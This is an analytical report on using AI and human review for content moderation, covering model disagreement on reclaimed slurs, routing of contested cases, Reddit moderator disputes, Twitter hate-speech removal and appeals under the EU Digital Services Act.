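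The result in 42 of the 50 combinations is weaker evidence than it sounds because all 50 reuse the same 300 memes and five models. Labels from a divided panel are also harder to match, and Indian raters agreed with each other less than American raters did. This disagreement can't fully explain the gap, because Mexican raters agreed even less and GPT-4o still matched their labels better than the Indian ones. The choice of memes may also have favoured American readers. The models date from 2024, so a platform should repeat the test on its own system before assuming it has the same bias.

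### Different models, different standards

Switching models can change a platform's policy in effect, even if the written policy stays the same. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million English sentences through seven systems. They built the sentences from templates so that the same insult appeared with each of 125 groups. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for a moderation service from the French company Mistral.

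Those averages are hard to compare, because 0.5 from one system may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. Sentences that use a slur in praise, like "All Xs are great people", give clearer evidence. For racial slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142, well below its flagging threshold of about 0.40. Evidently, Claude treated the slur itself as hateful, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the friendly sentence around it. Fasching and Lelkes didn't ask members of the groups which system was right, and the answer would depend on the speaker.

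Chance and Chang compared automated systems with raters from the targeted groups. They tested four general models, four moderation systems and Perspective API on posts containing slurs for gay men, Black people and women. Agreement with the raters' majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur for Black people, where nearly every system agreed with the raters less often than expected by chance. Raters judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

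The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The raters assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the models' task, as Chance and Chang describe it, left that out. The raters also disagreed a good deal with each other, so their majority labels are noisy and no system could have matched them closely. Neither point explains why some systems did so much better than others on the same posts.

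Definitions helped some models and made Llama 3 worse. When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general drop in scores that also raises the risk of missing real abuse. They are right about the risk, but their interpretation seems a little harsh, since scores for reclaimed uses fell about twice as much.

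*Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared five commercial moderation services and found that they both removed too much and missed too much speech about particular groups. *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that language models often disagree markedly about the same content and share no stable notion of hate speech. This evidence is strong enough that a platform should not treat models as interchangeable, but most of the systems studied were small or are now out of date, so it doesn't show how much the best current models differ.

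### Asking a model about its values

Researchers often give a model surveys about values that were designed for people, then report which country's respondents its answers most resemble. This takes much less work than testing the model on thousands of posts, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the results depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

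In one study, researchers gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the options could therefore make a model's answers appear closer to those of people in Japan or Brazil.

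Telling a model to answer as someone from a given country didn't work well either. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from people's answers as one country's answers were from another's. With a prompt tuned on real answers, they were still almost twice as far. Part of this gap may come from the method. If the human figures are national averages, even a real citizen who picks one option per question would be further from those averages than the averages are from each other.

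Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than those in others. The original test made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, but the preferences returned without it.

One can reply that the neutral answer doesn't disprove a bias, because people who say they have no preference may still lean one way when they have to choose, and some decisions don't allow a neutral answer. Khan and colleagues accept that survey results may hold in narrow circumstances, and they used a simpler calculation than the original study. Still, their result shows that neither format alone reveals a fixed set of values.

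Forced choices can give misleading results in moderation tests, as they do with human raters, so testers should allow "cannot tell" as an answer and check whether the model uses it when a needed fact is missing. A model's answers to general questions about slurs are a poor substitute for its decisions on actual posts.

### Meta's new enforcement systems

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. These figures don't measure how accurate the systems are in each language, and a system that handles both English and Kikuyu may still make far more mistakes in Kikuyu.

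The company also published some early results. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about accounts posing as the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.

These gains are useful, but they are little evidence of how well the systems handle reclaimed slurs. Whether an account belongs to a singer is a question of fact, with the same answer in Ecuador and Germany. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the systems can understand niche subcultures, regional code words and slang. But its example of a promising result is the detection of a fake shop that used a sporting goods company's logo, low prices and a suspicious web address. Spotting that shop took some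 skill, but it didn't require knowing how a group of friends talk.

Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and uses the system only once it consistently does better than the existing methods. This is sensible if the test includes enough contextual cases and the reviewers know the places concerned. To show that the systems can handle posts like the friends' photograph, Meta would have to publish both kinds of error for slur decisions, by language, with local raters' judgements for comparison. The average improvement it reported in November is not enough to show this.

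On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of language models for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks the public how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how well they work in languages with little training data, and how to test and audit them. The Board had welcomed Meta's plan in March for its potential to reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers distress. It had also warned that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and called for independent oversight and published data.

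The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, so it can examine decisions that academic researchers can't see. But the access is confidential, and the Board's report will be much more useful to others if Meta lets it publish error rates along with its recommendations.

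## Routing, reviewing and appealing contested cases

An automated system that scores the friends' photograph can leave it up, remove it or send it to a person. No large platform can have people review every post, so it has to guess which decisions a second look would change. Reddit's moderation logs are some of the best evidence on this, because they record what happened when moderators did look again.

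### Disputes between moderators

Reddit forums can choose to publish a log of every action their moderators take. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, collected five years of logs from 24 forums and kept only the approvals and removals, about 4.3 million actions. Volunteers took 56% of these and bots took 44%. The researchers counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

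In 87% of disputed sequences of moderation actions, a bot acted first and a human acted last. Usually the bot had removed a comment and the human restored it. Many of these bots match keywords. One removed a comment as racist because its author had jokingly called themselves a "europoor". Another, which enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", removed a comment containing "entrenched".

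Only 8% of disputed sequences ran from one human to another. In the same study, Alipour and colleagues also report that more than half of the actions in disputed cases were in cases that involved no bot, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. They don't explain the difference, so the share of disputes that bots cause is uncertain, though clearly large.

Correcting a keyword filter is routine work, but the harder disputes tended to be about what a user meant. Among comments with a recorded reason, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech and harassment were also more common among disputed cases, while moderators seldom disagreed about formatting rules.

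When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. They may be right, but 51 days is a small gap between people who may serve for years, and a junior moderator may hesitate to overrule a senior one who is wrong. Alipour and colleagues can't distinguish expertise from rank, because they treat the last action in each case as the correct one.

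The researchers then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model received the comment and the forum's name, description and rules. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 score (the average of its F1 scores for approvals and removals) of 0.61 on undisputed cases that only humans had handled, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot, and 0.51 on disputes between humans. It also scored 0.51 on undisputed cases involving a bot. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the model was barely better than guessing on the last two groups and not much better on the first two. Since one of the lowest scores was on undisputed cases, disagreement isn't the only thing that makes a case hard.

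Alipour and colleagues call improving the models "unpromising", because they think disputed cases are inherently harder. Their evidence is a measure called pointwise V-information:

PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that a model assigns to the final decision when given the comment, and p(y) is the probability it assigns without the comment. A comment that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 has a PVI of 0.68, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 has a PVI of −0.74. Disputes between humans generally had lower PVIs than undisputed human cases.

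A low value shows that one kind of model could explain little of the decision from the comment alone. The explanation may be in the rest of the thread or the user's history, which were available to moderators but not to the models. Better models with that context might explain much more, but they still couldn't settle a dispute between two moderators who both know the facts and want different rules.

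The 13.5% figure is also not an estimate for Reddit as a whole, because the forums had volunteered to publish their logs and most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The figure also leaves out comments that only one moderator reviewed but on which a second would have disagreed.

### A confident model and a divided public

The obvious way to choose cases for review is to send the ones the model is unsure about. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested this on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. Yadav deliberately included many comments that had split the raters. The model was a commercial one that returns probabilities instead of text and costs $0.000025 per comment.

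Yadav compared two signals. The first was the model's uncertainty about whether the comment was toxic, 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the model's estimated probability that it was. This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The second was the model's average uncertainty about six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat.

The test was to pick out the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1, the model's uncertainty scored 0.46 and the narrower questions scored 0.75. The model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to a sarcastic comment thanking someone for demonstrating their lack of a functioning brain, but only 59% of raters called it toxic.

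A model's confidence in its answer may not reflect how much people disagree about the case. If the model has learned that a slur is nearly always abuse, it might score the friends' caption at 0.97. A platform that reviewed only posts scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 would then remove the photograph without anybody looking at it.

The ranking reversed when Yadav compared how much each signal would reduce the platform's costs, counting both money and harm. The test set the cost of a missed violation at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a human review at 0.5. Sending reviewers the comments the model was least sure about reduced the total cost, while choosing comments by the narrower questions did hardly better than choosing at random.

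The posts most worth reviewing are those near the removal threshold, which need not be the ones that divide raters most evenly. If half the raters call a post toxic, and the platform treats that share as a probability, the expected loss is 2.5 for leaving the post up and 0.5 for removing it. A review also has a loss of 0.5, so it is no better than removal. If one rater in six calls the post toxic, the post is at the threshold. Leaving it up and removing it both have an expected loss of about 0.83, and a review reduces that by 0.33.

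This conclusion depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a wrongful removal. When it was only twice as bad, the narrower questions did better. The calculation also treats the share of raters who object as a probability, as did the calculation of the removal threshold in the two-region case. Using the model's uncertainty worked partly by luck, because the model exaggerated toxicity so much that comments it scored at 0.5 had offended only about 24% of raters, close to the removal threshold of 17%. Yadav recommends that a platform with accurate probabilities calculate the expected loss from each action directly.

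Some classifiers do detect disagreement. On a smaller set of 435 comments, specialised toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API were noticeably less confident where raters disagreed. The narrower questions did not work on a separate hate speech dataset, where they scored 0.52.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that four small open models became less certain as raters disagreed more. But when a model chose a label that no rater had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Low confidence may therefore catch some contested posts, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip review. The paper suggests sending doubtful cases to the reviewers whose judgements the model resembles least. If a model treats every use of a slur as abuse, those reviewers might well be gay men who use the word among friends.

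### Choosing which cases to send

Platforms can use several other signals, and each has a different weakness:

| Signal | What it helps to find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | Posts near the model's own dividing line | The friends' caption, if the model confidently misreads it |
| Predicted disagreement | Posts that would split a panel of raters | Disputes involving groups that the raters did not include |
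| Severity | Threats and posts that could endanger someone | Wrongful removals of harmless posts |
| Reach | Posts that many people will see | The photograph in the village group, where a few neighbours are enough |
| Region or language | Posts from places where the system makes more mistakes | Minorities and dialects within the region |

Platforms should usually review the most severe cases first, because a post that reveals to a man's neighbours that he is gay can harm him before a panel has voted. Reach helps to decide the order among posts of similar severity. Predicted disagreement among reviewers is more useful for choosing which cases to send to a policy expert or a mixed panel, since one extra reviewer would only add another opinion. Platforms also need to check some posts at random to find the cases that these signals miss.

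The number of reviewers a platform needs depends heavily on how long each review takes. If a platform makes 100,000 decisions a day and 13.5% of them are disputed, as in the Reddit logs, it has 13,500 cases to review each day. At 60 an hour, that takes 225 reviewer hours, or about 28 people working eight-hour days. If a tenth of the cases need 15 minutes each because someone has to read a thread or look up a word, the total rises to 540 hours.

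Even that assumes the platform knows which cases are disputed. If only half of the cases it flags are disputed, it has to review 27,000 to find them all. A reviewer can easily see within one minute that "entrenched" is harmless, but probably can't work out in that time whether six men in a photograph are the author's friends.

### What Twitter removed

Tonneau and colleagues, who estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, also examined whether Twitter prioritised the most harmful posts for moderation. They labelled tweets according to Twitter's own policy in eight languages, including Arabic, English, German and Spanish, with separate samples from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. The tweets were posted in September 2022, and the researchers checked five months later which were still online.

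Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. This figure overstates enforcement because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which are certainly the platform's doing, accounted for 8.6%. After adjusting for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets, the difference was at most a few points.

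The researchers found no sign that Twitter gave priority to violent hate speech or to hateful tweets that drew a lot of early attention. Hateful tweets were so rare in the sample that the study could have missed modest differences. Twitter also changed owners during the five months, although the researchers attribute most of the result to the team in place before the change.

Every classifier tested either missed much of the hate speech or flagged many acceptable tweets, and better software alone would not have solved this problem. But about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so reviewers could find many of them by reading the highest-scoring tweets first.

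A simulated moderation system ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, then had three people review each one, at 100 tweets an hour per person. With as many moderators as X reported in 2023, the system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. English, French and German users would have benefited, but tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have stayed almost unmoderated. Preventing most engagement with hateful tweets took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

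Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue (about $66 million), while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of global turnover. For German tweets, the same reduction would have cost about $21 million, while the maximum fine under the German law then in force was €50 million. For all eight languages together, it would have cost 7.9% of revenue.

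Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate speech reflects companies' spending choices more than technical limits. Their figures support this for clear hate speech, but comparing the cost of moderation with the maximum fine overstates the financial incentive to moderate, because a company will weigh that cost against the fine it expects to pay. Spending 1.3% of revenue every year to avoid a fine of 10% of revenue makes financial sense only if the chance of that fine is above 13% a year. German regulators had mostly fined companies for reporting and procedural failures, and Twitter removed no more hate speech in German than in other languages.

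The simulation also assumes that reviewers correctly identify hateful tweets. Ranking by score would bring the friends' caption to a reviewer quickly, but the decision would still depend on who reviewed it.

### Who reviews the case and what they see

Moderators in the Tigray study were often sent posts in a language they could read but a dialect they didn't know. It would be better to match reviewers to posts by dialect and subject as well as language, and to let them pass a case on without penalty. Otherwise, reviewers whose pay or job depends on speed and on agreement with the majority have good reason to guess.

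Outsourced reviewers usually have little time and no power to change a bad rule. Regional specialists inside the company can follow local news, ask colleagues about a new use of a word and report problems with a rule to the policy team. Since these specialists handle far fewer cases, it makes sense to send them the ones that raise a question affecting many other posts, such as whether "tugeges" still belongs on Kenya's slur list.

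Platforms also rely on outside organisations. Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives local groups a direct channel for reporting dangerous posts. These groups often know about a threat before the company does, but Internews, a media charity that belonged to the programme, reported in *Safety at Stake* (2023) that some partners waited months for a reply, even about urgent threats. Local groups can be parties to a conflict, so a platform should treat their reports as expert evidence but still check them.

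Platforms need a separate team for wars and riots, because a harmless phrase can become a call to violence within days. Meta adopted a crisis protocol in 2022 after the Oversight Board asked for one. On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, and false rumours about the killer helped set off riots. Meta declared Britain a high-risk location on 6 August, a week after the riots began. The Board later criticised the company for acting too slowly.

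Even a good reviewer needs enough context to judge a case. For the friends' photograph, that means the whole post, the replies from the six men, any earlier reports and the author's explanation if he has appealed. Missing images may have caused the mistake in the Brazilian case about lesbian couples. The platform should probably hide the model's score until the reviewer has decided, because people tend to go along with a machine's recommendation. Showing reviewers more can also invade users' privacy, and a reviewer doesn't need to read a man's private messages to find out whether he is gay.

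### Turning a decision into guidance

A platform can learn much more from a contested case if the reviewer records which fact settled it. If the replies settled it, future reviewers need to see replies. If a word has changed its meaning, the slur list needs updating. If two reviewers knew all the facts and still disagreed, the policy team has to choose between their readings. The Reddit logs contained a usable reason for only about 16% of comments, so even the moderators of those forums couldn't easily look up the reasons for most of their decisions.

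The team can then add the case to its golden set, paired with a version that differs in the deciding fact.

The Oversight Board also uses precedent, and does so in public. Under its charter, earlier decisions have precedential value and are "highly persuasive" when the facts or policies are substantially similar. Meta has promised to apply each decision to identical posts in a similar context where feasible. Some of the Board's wider recommendations have also changed Meta's rules, including its rule on the word "shaheed".

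The user who posted the friends' photograph could cite the Board's 2022 decision to restore the post about Arabic slurs. Meta could reply that the caption on the Arabic post included an explanation of its purpose, while his caption has none. The Board would then have to decide whether the earlier decision depended on that explanation. A precedent is most useful when the Board has stated which facts mattered, and it can go out of date, as a slur list can. The Board also hears only a tiny fraction of the cases that users send it, so many kinds of dispute have no precedent.

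### Challenging a decision in the European Union

The author first appeals to Meta. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer an internal appeal and forbids them to decide it by automated means alone. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions in this way since the Act came into force, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

To report illegal content, people first have to find the form. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes a reporting tool that took 11 to 20 clicks to reach, which Meta has agreed to cut to two. The European Commission announced on 30 November 2026, in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, that this and other commitments, including changes to internal appeals, were now binding. Meta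 has four months to carry them out.

If Meta rejects the appeal, the author can take it to an independent dispute body without going to court. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays the fees, whoever wins. People can also challenge a decision to leave a post up, so the friend who receives the photograph every hour could go to one of these bodies if Meta rejected his report.

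One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, whose reviewers work in Dublin. It asks the platform for the post and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own policy, including its exceptions, with reference to human rights. It could therefore tell Meta to apply its exception for reclaimed slurs, but it would not rewrite the exception. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average of 65 days for a decision between April 2025 and March 2026, by which time few people would still be looking at pictures of the march.

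The decisions are not binding, though platforms must engage with the process in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok followed the outcome in nearly 90% of its cases handled by User Rights, a body in Berlin, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13% of theirs. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and so have an interest in the system's success, but that interest does not easily explain the difference between the two companies.

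The dispute body often never sees the post it is asked to rule on. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. The user then formally wins, although nobody independent has considered whether the post broke the rules.

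Sullivan and colleagues object that the fees, which lawmakers intended to encourage quality, now reward dispute bodies for handling as many cases as possible. A body paid per case has a reason to attract more cases, and perhaps to please the users who bring them. It is not known whether this has affected decisions, and Sullivan and colleagues call for research on the question. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, also lists fees among five problem areas, as well as the sharing of case information and the implementation of decisions.

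The system may also come to matter more for volunteer-run forums. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms in August 2026, which brings stricter duties and direct Commission supervision.

### Why overturn rates don't measure accuracy

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report. This rate covers only disputed decisions, so it doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall.

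People appeal when they think they have a good case. Imagine a platform that makes a million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. If 5% of the users who were wronged appeal, and 0.05% of the others do, an appeals body that makes no mistakes will receive 1,000 good appeals and 490 bad ones. It will overturn 67% of the decisions it reviews, although the platform was right 98% of the time.

A worse platform can have a lower overturn rate. If another platform gets 10% of a million decisions wrong, and users appeal 5% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones, the appeals body will receive 5,000 good appeals and 9,000 bad ones. It will overturn only 36% of the decisions appealed. Making appeals easier could produce this result, because more people with weak cases would appeal.

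The centre's own data show how much its overturn rate depends on which cases reach it. In the year to March 2026, it reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70%. Many of these cases came from organisations that collect examples of hate speech. It overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed for digiQ, a Slovak group that reported attacks on Roma, migrants and others. For posts that platforms had removed as hate speech, the category closest to the friends' photograph, it overturned 35 of 77 decisions, or 45%.

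Default decisions can change the overturn rate substantially. In the same year, the centre overturned 1,714 decisions after review, upheld 1,193 and issued 7,378 default decisions. Its overturn rate was 59% without the defaults, but counting them as overturns raises it to 88%. The recent rise to 74% may also reflect a change in the kinds of case the centre receives. Fraud and scams became its largest category between April and September 2026. In the period covered by the earlier report, it had reviewed only 45 decisions to leave up suspected scams and overturned 80% of them.

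Appeals are still useful for finding mistakes that a platform's own checks miss. A Slovak slur that gets past the filters a hundred times is a problem whatever the overall error rate. But to estimate that rate, someone has to review a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed, because the overturn rate leaves out users who don't know they can appeal or who fear drawing attention to themselves.
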